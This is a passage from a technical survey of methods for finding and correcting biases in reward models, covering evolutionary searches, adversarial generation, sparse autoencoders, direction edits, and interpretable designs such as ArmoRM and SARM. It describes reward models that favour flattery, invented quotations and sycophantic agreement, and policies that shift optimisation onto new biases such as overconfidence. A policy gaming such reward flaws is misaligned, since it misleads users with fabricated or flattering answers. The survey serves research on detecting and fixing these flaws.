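A simpler method, best-of-N search, proposes many attributes at once, tests them all and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues compared this with two evolutionary versions, each testing 320 attributes in total. Five rounds with four variations per survivor gave the best results, followed by three rounds with eight variations, and best-of-N came last. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced biases that passed validation, so the ranking is tentative. The history of triple spacing is better evidence that several rounds help, since the search took three changes to get from a typo to triple spacing.

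To find out what the search might miss, the researchers planted biases in a reward model. They added a fixed bonus to the scores of answers that opened with a word such as "Sure", used section headers or contained lists. A second copy of the reward model, with a penalty instead of a bonus, served as the judge. They added random noise to both sets of scores to imitate the effects of everything else in an answer.

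The proposer often named the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. With so little information in the scores, it was probably naming whatever stood out in the answers, such as openings, headers and lists, rather than inferring the attribute from the scores. It did best when the attribute was neither rare nor nearly universal among the answers. An attribute that no sampled answer has can enter the search only through later variations, which this experiment didn't test. Wang and colleagues conclude that they have probably not missed any obvious and pervasive bias, but the experiment gives little information about rare ones.

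A method that finds one planted bias may not find another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in language models, rather than reward models, and used an AI agent to look for them. Race was the easiest to find and age the hardest. In one age case, an agent with an extra tool for steering the model's internal state pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested whether the patient's age mattered.

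### Generating failures without describing them

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, skip the description and use the reward model to write answers that it scores wrongly. Their method, REFORM, can produce a bad answer with a high score. It starts with $\pi^-$, a language model trained on reversed preferences so that it writes bad answers. At each step the method takes the five most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximises

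$$r(x,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $v$ is the candidate token. The first term raises the reward, the second keeps the text fluent, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. To produce good answers with low scores, the method uses a well-behaved model and steers it toward lower reward.

REFORM doesn't need a list of attributes, and the failures it finds are specific to the reward model being tested. In experiments with reward models built on Mistral 7B, it found more good answers with wrongly low scores than the attribute-based rewrites of Jiang and colleagues did. It had no such advantage in finding bad answers with wrongly high scores. Letting it choose from ten or more tokens uncovered more of these but made the text less readable.

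The developers can then add the failures to the training data with correct labels, which can partly repair the reward model even if they don't know what was wrong with it. Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to influence training most, and retrained from scratch. The new reward models were on average 35% to 45% more robust when someone padded answers, or capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words in them. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, those drops are about three and nine pairs, which could be chance.

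REFORM doesn't show the developer why a response gets a low score. One prompt asked how to attack a bank's computers. Both original answers discussed methods, and the reward model gave them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which scored −1.21. Pathmanathan and Huang label this a failure over capitalisation. But the low score may have been due to the spelling, or to the refusal itself, which would be far more serious. To find out, a developer would have to rewrite the refusal in normal English and score it again.

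Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that someone still has to analyse the examples to find the reasons behind them. The two methods could work together, because the failures REFORM finds would give the proposer in the evolutionary search unusual answers that ordinary samples don't provide.

### A judge in place of people

The evolutionary search reports only candidates that the reward model favors and the LLM judge disfavors. If the two models share a bias, $J(A)$ rises above 0.5 and the search tends to discard the candidate. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose the more flattering of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A search that relied on such a judge could therefore miss flattery, one of the biases developers most want to find.

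LLM judges may also have an unintended preference for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted text with plain prose on 30 pairs with the same content. Two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, yet four of five LLM judges chose the formatted version almost every time. The human sample is tiny, but the disagreement between the two people is hard to reconcile with the judges' near-unanimous preference.

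The judge can also reject something people would welcome. A suggestion to talk to a professional may seem patronising to someone who only asked whether Tupac is still alive, but welcome to someone frightened by a conspiracy theory. Wang and colleagues checked the final list themselves and published sample pairs so that readers can form their own view.

That check covers only the candidates the judge let through. To catch shared biases, people would also have to look at some discarded candidates that raised the reward a lot. Developers could also search for the judge's own biases. *BiasScope* (2026) does this by having a second language model study a judge's mistakes and the explanations it gives for them. But this requires verdicts known to be wrong, which are hard to find for questions of taste.

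### When the description is too narrow

For questions about made-up events, the search found a preference for quotations from named officials. One prompt asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly enabled cross-platform play. The original answer was that this could not be verified, and the rewrite added an invented statement from the game's developer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the preference for fake quotations was one case of a broader preference, so they wrote a new attribute by hand for specific invented details that are not obviously false. It added 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotations, but the judge preferred it in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a prediction that 93% of people would choose the answer with the invented details. Training the model only against fake quotations might have left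 most of this preference in place.

Several of the other findings may have a common cause too. On conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour, many of the original answers were bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." The rewrites added a sentence about distress, or about how people get caught. Perhaps the reward model scores a refusal higher when anything follows it. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this. If that raised the score by as much, one broader description would replace several of the ten and would also predict how the model scores additions that the search never tried.

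## Reading and editing the model's internal workings

The rewrites and searches described so far need only the reward model's scores. A developer who also has the weights can follow the calculation that produces a score. Doing so might show where a preference for triple spaces or invented quotations arises, and perhaps let the developer remove it without retraining.

### Splitting the score

As before, the score is $r=\eta^\top\phi+b$: the reward head's weights applied to the final internal state, plus a constant. The state is itself a sum. A typical reward model has a few dozen layers, each with two components: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes the result. Each component adds its output to a running total that starts as the vector for the last token. If $c_0$ is that vector and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are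 the outputs, then

$$r=\eta^\top c_0+\eta^\top c_1+\dots+\eta^\top c_n+b$$

Each term is a number of points, so the score splits into one contribution per component. (A normalisation step rescales the total before it reaches the head, so the split is exact only with that scaling held fixed for each answer.)

Suppose the reward model that gave the earlier pair scores of 2.0 and 0.6 has three components and a state of only two numbers. The reward head multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 1, and the starting vector and the constant are zero.

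| Component | Output for answer 1 | Output for answer 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.0 |
| Middle | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.3) | 0.2 |
| Late | (0, 1.4) | (0, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| Total | (1, 2.0) | (0, 0.6) | 1.4 |

The late component supplies 1.2 points of the 1.4-point lead, and the early one supplies nothing.

Nadaf used the reward-lens library to calculate such contributions for two reward models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, Skywork and ArmoRM, on about 695 preference pairs each. To see when a preference forms, the library multiplies the running total after each layer by the reward head's weights, as if the network ended there. It then records how deep the gap between the two answers' scores first reaches half its final size. In Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness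 or verbosity. In ArmoRM, which combines several objectives, the averages ranged from 64% to 78% and individual pairs varied much more. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of the pairs in every category Nadaf reports.

### Swapping components

These results suggest looking for a bias in the last few layers. But a contribution includes only what a component adds directly to the score, and a component can also affect the score through later components that use its output.

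In the toy model, suppose the first number in the state records whether the answer includes an example. The reward head gives this number no weight, but the middle and late components add more points when it is 1. If we run the network on answer 1 but swap in the early component's output from answer 2, the later components behave as they did for answer 2 and the score falls from 2.0 to 0.6. Swapping the early component therefore removes the whole lead, even though that component contributes nothing to the lead directly. Conversely, if a later component adds more whenever an earlier one adds less, swapping the earlier one may barely change the score, however large its direct contribution.

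Nadaf performed this swap for all 64 components of both models and compared their ranking by effect with their ranking by contribution. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so components with large contributions did not tend to have large effects. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP, whose contribution was unremarkable, changed the score by 30.31 points.

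Each of these averages is taken over three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. For one pair, swapping every component takes about 30 minutes on a data-centre processor, while calculating the contributions takes about ten seconds.

The two extreme figures also need care. Nadaf attributes the near-zero effect to parallel paths that make up for a missing late MLP, but only the normalisation step follows the last MLP, so no later layer can compensate. Swapping it should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. The near-zero effect would make sense if the last MLP adds about 5.60 points to both. The 30.31-point effect is hard to interpret because exchanging the entire answer would change the score only by the gap between the two answers, which averaged 6.4 points on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Combining one answer's early activations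 with the rest of the other answer may have put the network into a state that no real text produces. The experiment is good evidence that contributions can't replace causal tests, but weak evidence about which layers matter.

### Turning directions into words

Even a correct finding about the last MLP is not an explanation a developer can use, because it doesn't name an attribute. Sparse autoencoders are meant to supply the names. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them:

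$$\phi\approx\sum_i f_i d_i + d_0 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r\approx\sum_i f_i\,(\eta^\top d_i)+\text{constant}$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and most of these values are zero. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the state accurately while using few features. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a feature for apologies has strength 3 and its direction is worth 0.2 points per unit, the feature adds 0.6 points to the score. The formula on the right applies only to the state that reaches the reward head. If the autoencoder works on an earlier layer, later layers can change how much a feature adds to the score. Nadaf proposes checking whether a few features account for most of the score, but has not yet done so.

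In an early attempt in 2024, researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features. The researchers looked for the features whose removal changed the score most, then wrote short answers to test their guesses about what those features did. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with web addresses or repeated text, and it scored "I don't know" below an irrelevant fact about Paris. It gave higher scores to answers that conceded the user was right or just added "Thank you. No problem!" Removing the matching features usually closed only part of the gap in score, so the features were at best a partial explanation. The search also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000.

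Other researchers asked whether reading high-scoring answers and editing them by hand would have revealed the same preferences without an autoencoder. Nobody had made that comparison. Some also suspected that such crude preferences reflected a weak reward model and inconsistent data more than reward models in general, or that the short test answers were too unlike the training data.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, automated more of the naming. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on safety preferences, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on states three-quarters of the way through each network. To find the features relevant to safety, they compared each feature's total activity in preferred answers, $a_i^+$, with its total in rejected ones, $a_i^-$:

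$$s_i=\frac{a_i^+-a_i^-}{a_i^++a_i^-+C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average total across all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. With totals of 90 and 10 and $C=100$, $s_i$ is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety. Its ratings matched human ratings more than 80% of the time on a sample of 500 features.

The top feature had a value of 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. By the formula, a positive value means the feature is more active in the preferred answers, which is surprising for such content. Perhaps refusals that name the harm activate it, or perhaps 0.59 is an absolute value. Either way, readers can't tell from the description alone whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

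Automatic descriptions can also overstate the complexity of what a feature detects. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined a feature that a language model had described as "sections highlighting key features or attributes". The texts that activated it most showed that it responded to the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type.

Comparing features between good and bad answers can mislead even when the features are described correctly. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found features in a language model that separated high-reward from low-reward reasoning very cleanly. Much of the difference was whether the solution was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the others. Three cues visible in the text, including length and the box, were enough to rank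 a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one 70% of the time. A feature labelled "good reasoning" from this comparison might instead detect a boxed answer. Telling the two apart requires adding or removing the box without changing the reasoning.

### Removing a direction from the reward head

If an attribute corresponds to a direction in the final state, removing it takes one line of algebra. Researchers collect the states for answers with and without the attribute, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction $p$. They then remove whatever part of the state lies along it:

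$$\eta^\top\big(\phi-(p^\top\phi)\,p\big)=\big(\eta-(p^\top\eta)\,p\big)^\top\phi$$

The right-hand side shows that editing the state has the same effect as editing the reward head once. After the edit, moving the state along $p$ no longer changes the score.

How well this works depends on what else $p$ contains. Suppose the state has two numbers, detail and length, and the reward head gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. If the long and short examples differ only in length, $p$ is (0, 1) and the new weights are 1 and 0, as intended. If the long examples are also more detailed, $p$ might be (0.6, 0.8). The new weights are then 0.4 and −0.3, so the edited model gives detail less than half its original weight and penalises length.

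Real directions seem to mix attributes. Nadaf built directions for six concepts in this way, and adding any of them to Skywork's internal state raised the score. The six included confidence and hedging, which are near-opposites, so their directions probably share something that neither name describes.

The most systematic test of such edits is *One Bias After Another*, which covers five reward models. To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, the same answer padded to about 480 words, and an incorrect answer of about 180 words. They measured how much more often each reward model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one when the correct answer was padded. To test the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell. The table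 gives both measures in percentage points, before and after the edit. The last column shows how often the unedited model favored a response that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, on questions it otherwise got right.

| Reward model | Effect of padding | Loss from hedging | Agrees with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 43% |
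| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 31% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer answers, but the four newer models favour shorter ones, probably because their developers chose training data to counter the familiar bias. The edit reduced both biases, though only slightly for Skywork-Llama. It also nearly eliminated the loss from hedging, while the models' scores still depended on how confident an answer sounded. When an edited model ranked the plain answers correctly, it still tended to score the direct version higher, and when it ranked them wrongly, it more often scored the hedged version higher. A third bias, towards answers in a certain position in a list, fell clearly in some models and not at all in others. With all the corrections combined, average accuracy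 on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The researchers could not reduce sycophantic agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other loss. This fits the toy example with mixed directions. If users in the training data were often right, the directions for agreement and correctness in the state would be similar. The researchers also class a weaker sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as too complex for a linear correction.

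Correcting some failures may require removing several directions. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, the test that He and colleagues also used. In its professional half, flawed legal and policy answers match good ones in length and structure but cite fake authorities or omit caveats or steps of the argument. For each reward model, the researchers took the three or four kinds of flaw it handled worst, computed one direction for each kind from the pairs the model had ranked wrongly, and removed all these directions from the reward head. Across eight reward models, accuracy rose by 15 to 36 points on new pairs with the same kinds of flaw and changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points on other kinds.

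### Do named features make better edits?

None of these edits used a sparse autoencoder. Sun and colleagues argue that one is necessary for effective debiasing. They wrote 500 answers in two versions, with and without Markdown formatting, and picked the ten autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. They then set those features to zero while the reward model was scoring.

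They tested this on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is better formatted in Hard pairs, the right answer is better formatted in Easy pairs, and both answers are formatted the same way in Normal pairs. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. This is close to the effect of removing only a preference for formatting.

When Sun and colleagues instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain states, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, where 50% is chance. They subtracted the same vector from every state at each chosen layer, whether or not the answer had any formatting. The edits to the reward head remove only as much of a direction as each state contains, and they work without an autoencoder. The comparison therefore shows that subtracting a fixed vector fails, but not whether an autoencoder works better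 than an edit that adjusts to each state.

The ten features also didn't transfer safely to another model. Features chosen on a Skywork model raised Tulu's score on Hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its score on Normal pairs, where formatting should be irrelevant, from 73.8% to 63.4%.

Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. The search stopped at layer 9 because the autoencoders came from the underlying language model and reproduced the reward model's later states poorly. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, likewise found that the neurons most correlated with length, bold type and three other style attributes were mainly in early layers. This is compatible with preferences forming late, since early layers could detect the formatting and later ones convert it into points. Holding these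 neurons at typical values to correct the bias raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardBench only from 86.7% to 86.8%, while subtracting 0.001 points per character raised it to 89.7%. However, the length penalty lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) combines named features with edits to the reward head. It trains a variant of a sparse autoencoder with one feature reserved for each attribute on a list, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. Training ties each feature to its attribute using measured differences between answers and controlled rewrites. For each attribute, the method then finds the direction in which the state tends to move as the feature becomes more active, and calculates how much of that direction to remove from the reward head without losing too much accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.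 Given a new dataset, it uses the answers and their scores, without any labels, to estimate which attributes affect the scores most, and applies the edits for those attributes.

The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. The middle column is a method that trains the reward model further on modified data.

| Benchmark | Original | Further training | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
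| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, 18 points, is on pairs chosen because style and human preference conflict. The original models scored far below chance on these pairs, and the edited ones score at about chance. A model that simply penalized good style would also improve on these pairs, though the limit on lost accuracy for ordinary pairs gives some protection against that.

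When the researchers edited the reward head along each feature's own dictionary direction, the gains on the three benchmarks shrank to about half a point. A feature can therefore be good at detecting length even if length affects the score through a different direction. The direction that produced larger gains includes everything that tends to change along with length, so it probably includes some things a developer would rather keep.

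*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) avoids the mismatch by training a reward model whose score depends on autoencoder features from the start.

### When one bias replaces another

An edit can pass all these tests and still make the trained policy worse. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per word and subtracts 0.3 points for a hedge, and a typical hedge takes 20 words. Those words add 0.2 points, so a hedge lowers the score by 0.1 overall. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy's odds of hedging are $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ times those of the starting model. If a developer removes the credit for length, a hedge lowers the score by the full 0.3 points, and the factor drops to $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. The edit removed the length bias as planned and left the penalty for hedging unchanged, but it made the policy's odds of hedging about seven times lower.

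Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found something similar in real training. (Three of them had also worked on *One Bias After Another*.) They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, and repeated each run with four random seeds. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the changes.

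The researchers attribute this to optimisation moving from length to confidence, which the reward model also favours. Some of the lost accuracy could simply come from the pressure to be brief, which leaves a model less room to work towards an answer. The penalty applied to the final score and not to anything inside the reward model, so the experiment suggests that internal edits could cause similar problems but doesn't test one. The researchers did re-test the linear length correction from *One Bias After Another* by having the edited reward model choose among many candidate answers. The chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models.

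Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no benchmark with a fixed set of answers can rule the problem out. They construct four cases with the same reward model, edit and benchmark data, which differ only in the language model that training starts from. After training, one case is a clean success, one is a success with a side effect, one replaces the old bias with a new one, and one overcorrects. Every possible benchmark score is identical in all four, even if it is calculated from the true quality of each answer, because the benchmark's answers are not the ones the policy writes after training. In the hedging example, a test set with few hedged answers would show little beyond the removal of the length bias.

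They propose using the edited reward model with at least two different policies, either to train them or to select among their candidate answers, and measuring correctness together with length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough information to show that a bias was gone rather than replaced by another.

BiasReducer, published four months later, comes closer. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model, each once with the original reward model and once with an edited one. The Qwen model's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. The Llama model's average answer grew from 301 words to 318 with the original and shrank to 291 with the edited one. For both models, an LLM judge found less sycophancy with the edited reward model, and quality about as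 high or higher. The main results don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty.

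## Reward models built to be explained

Before developers can edit a finished reward model, they have to find where it represents an attribute. They can avoid this search by designing the model so that its score is a visible combination of named parts:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

Here $c_k(x,y)$ is the answer's score on attribute $k$, such as helpfulness or safety, and $w_k(x)$ is that attribute's weight, which may change with the prompt. An ordinary reward head also computes a weighted sum, but its thousands of terms don't correspond to named attributes.

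Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and safety. One prompt is about repairing a bicycle and another is about combining two medicines. Each prompt gets a detailed answer and a cautious one. For simplicity, the two detailed answers have the same attribute scores, and so do the two cautious ones. The points columns show how much each attribute adds to the detailed answer's lead over the cautious one.

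| Attribute | Detailed answer | Cautious answer | Bicycle: weight | Bicycle: points | Medicines: weight | Medicines: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | +1.8 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Safety | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −2.1 |
| Total | | | | +1.5 | | −1.5 |

The table shows why the detailed answer wins on bicycles and loses on medicines. A developer can also predict the effect of changing the weight on safety, because the cautious answer wins whenever that weight is above 0.4.

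### ArmoRM and its 19 scores

ArmoRM is an early reward model designed to be explained. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from FsfairX, the ordinary Llama 3 reward model that He and colleagues later studied with RewardExplainer. They froze its network and replaced the reward head with a linear layer that outputs 19 scores.

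They fitted this layer to ratings instead of preference pairs, because a pair records only which answer was preferred. Two answers rated 5 and 1 would look the same as two rated 3 and 2. The ratings came from eight datasets, some graded by people and some by GPT-4. No dataset covered all 19 scores, so they skipped the missing scores during training.

A small gating network reads the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It learned to set them from about a million preference pairs. Safety is meant to count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem.

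Most of the 19 scores tended to rise with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative can't cancel this out. The researchers therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$R=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the gating weight. They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

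On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and FsfairX 83.6. Both models compute the same internal state, so the whole gain comes from how ArmoRM turns that state into a score. Most of the gain came on difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and on reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. The result shows that a model with named parts can be at least as accurate as the one it came from, but not that naming the parts improves accuracy, because the new parts also learned from detailed ratings that ordinary reward models don't use.

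The evidence that developers can adjust the parts is much weaker. Wang and colleagues argue that if 60% of a score came from length, a developer could shift that weight to helpfulness, but they don't test this in their experiments.

The weights can also be baffling. The documentation published with ArmoRM includes an example prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest weight is 0.199 for code complexity, followed by −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. These are the exact weights the model uses, but code complexity is no reason to prefer one list of synonyms to another. The gating network was trained only to predict preferences, so nothing in its training favoured weights that make sense to a reader.

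The list of labels has problems too. Helpfulness appears twice, because two datasets defined it differently. Two of the scores rate overall quality, which is what a reader wanted explained. Two more, "prometheus-score" and "argilla-judge-lm", don't name an attribute.

### Concept bottlenecks and which labels to buy

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for its repeated labels and untested individual scores. They propose a concept bottleneck, a network that first predicts named concepts and bases its output only on them. They use one list of ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For each concept, a label records which of two answers is better. The network learns from these labels and overall preferences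 at the same time, and gives each concept score a mean and a spread to show how uncertain it is.

GPT-4o supplied the labels in the experiments. If people supplied them, 10,000 pairs would require 100,000 judgments on top of the usual preferences. Laguna and colleagues therefore let the model choose which labels to buy, using expected information gain. Let $s$ be the unknown label for one concept on one pair, and let $\theta$ stand for any version of the model that fits the data so far. The gain from buying the label is

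$$\text{EIG}=H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(s\mid\theta)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(s\mid\theta))\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for even odds and 0 for certainty. The first term is the uncertainty of the versions' averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.

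If two versions of the model both give a 50% chance that the first answer is more coherent, each term is 1 bit and the gain is zero, because the versions agree and the label can't show which of them is right. If one version instead gives a 90% chance that the first answer is safer and the other gives 10%, their average is still 50%, so the first term is still 1 bit. But each version alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits and the safety label is the better one to collect.

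Over five random seeds, this rule improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than the alternatives. A rule that combined a concept's uncertainty with its influence on the reward came second. Choosing the concepts with the widest spread made little difference, perhaps because some judgments stay noisy no matter how many labels are collected.

Accuracy on overall preferences was similar under every rule for acquiring labels. Because the experiment compares these rules with each other, it doesn't show how much, if at all, the bottleneck reduces accuracy relative to an ordinary reward model. The main experiments also don't test whether a developer can change a weight and get the intended result.

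### SARM and learned features

SARM, the design in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, needs no attribute labels. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary web text, using the internal state halfway through a Llama 3 model at the end of each sentence. They then discarded the upper half of the network, froze the autoencoder's encoder and attached a reward head directly to its features:

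$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i(x,y)$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and only a small fraction of the features are active for any answer. The weights $w_i$ are the same for every prompt, so there is no gating network to explain. The lower layers and the reward head were trained on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o then named the features from texts that activated them.

The next table compares SARM, built from half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2.

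| Category | Skywork-Llama | SARM |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Precise instructions | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 63.9 |
| Safety | 94.2 | 91.3 |
| Focus | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| Ties | 71.7 | 79.6 |
| Overall | 71.8 | 73.6 |

About two-thirds of SARM's lead comes from Ties, where several answers are equally good. ArmoRM scored 66.5 overall. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, SARM's score dropped to 68.4, so the learned features contribute to its accuracy.

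To test whether the parts can be adjusted, the researchers picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and barely changed for all other answers, including the rejected answers to the same prompts. This is the most direct evidence of control for any of the three designs. But changing the weight can't affect answers in which the feature is inactive, so the experiment mainly shows that the feature is active mostly in the preferred answers to safety prompts. The researchers tested only one feature, and they measured scores rather than the behaviour of a policy trained on them.

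The names GPT-4o gave the features are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o named one feature "ethical considerations", but the texts that activated it included "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature named "guidance and support" also responded to friendly closing lines. Both features have positive weights, so SARM may partly be rewarding polite endings, and a developer who read only the names would miss this. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, a feature named "profanity" responds to "I made a decision to stop cussing." If the reward head penalises that feature, it will also penalise an answer that helps someone to stop swearing.

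SARM's explanations are also long. In the version built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 144 features are active at once, and each adds to or subtracts from the reward. Cutting this to 48 lowered the RewardBench 2 score only from 62.5 to 62.0, so explanations could be a third as long with almost no loss of accuracy, though 48 terms would still be too many for most readers to take in.

### An audit of ArmoRM's labels

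Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested only ArmoRM's combined score. In 2026 an independent researcher tested each of the 19 scores separately by checking how often it ranked the answer people preferred above the other. The researcher used 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers, and reported that only one score predicted these choices better than chance. Seventeen scores beat chance on RewardBench, and 18 did on HelpSteer2, where people rated answers on five attributes.

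The researcher also used the HelpSteer2 ratings for a more precise test, selecting pairs in which the answers differed by at least two points on one attribute and by no more than one point on any other. The table shows how often each score was higher for the preferred answer or, in these targeted pairs, for the answer rated higher on that attribute.

| ArmoRM score | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, all attributes | HelpSteer2, targeted |
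|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The audit concludes that the scores work but that this can't be seen on HH-RLHF, because its answers differ in many ways at once. This is convincing for verbosity, since an accurate verbosity score should be higher for the longer answer even when people prefer the shorter one. The 39% on HH-RLHF is therefore no evidence against the label.

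The choice of pairs may explain more of the gap. The audit used the first 800 pairs in the dataset instead of a random sample. If most of them were comparisons of harmfulness, people would often have chosen a brief refusal over a fuller answer to a dangerous request. Scores for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity would then all fall below 50%, as they did.

A less favourable reading is that the scores work mainly on data similar to their training data. HelpSteer2 is the successor to HelpSteer, which supplied the ratings for the five scores in the table. HelpSteer2 counts as independent in the audit because ArmoRM never trained on it, but the two datasets share attributes and a rating scale. Success on HelpSteer2 is therefore weaker evidence that the scores work more broadly than success on an unrelated dataset would be.

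The pass mark also exaggerates the contrast. On HH-RLHF, a score had to reach 65% to pass, which is demanding because people's agreement on such choices can be as low as 63%, as Casper and colleagues report. With 800 pairs, a score above about 54% is unlikely to be due to chance, and at least four scores cleared that level. On HelpSteer2, scores as low as 57.8% passed the audit, and four of the five scores in the table would fail if the mark were 65%.

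The audit also reports results for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which appear in ArmoRM's official list of 19, so some of its other names may be attached to the wrong scores. Such errors wouldn't change the counts of passing scores, but the score that did no better than chance on HH-RLHF may not be "safety".

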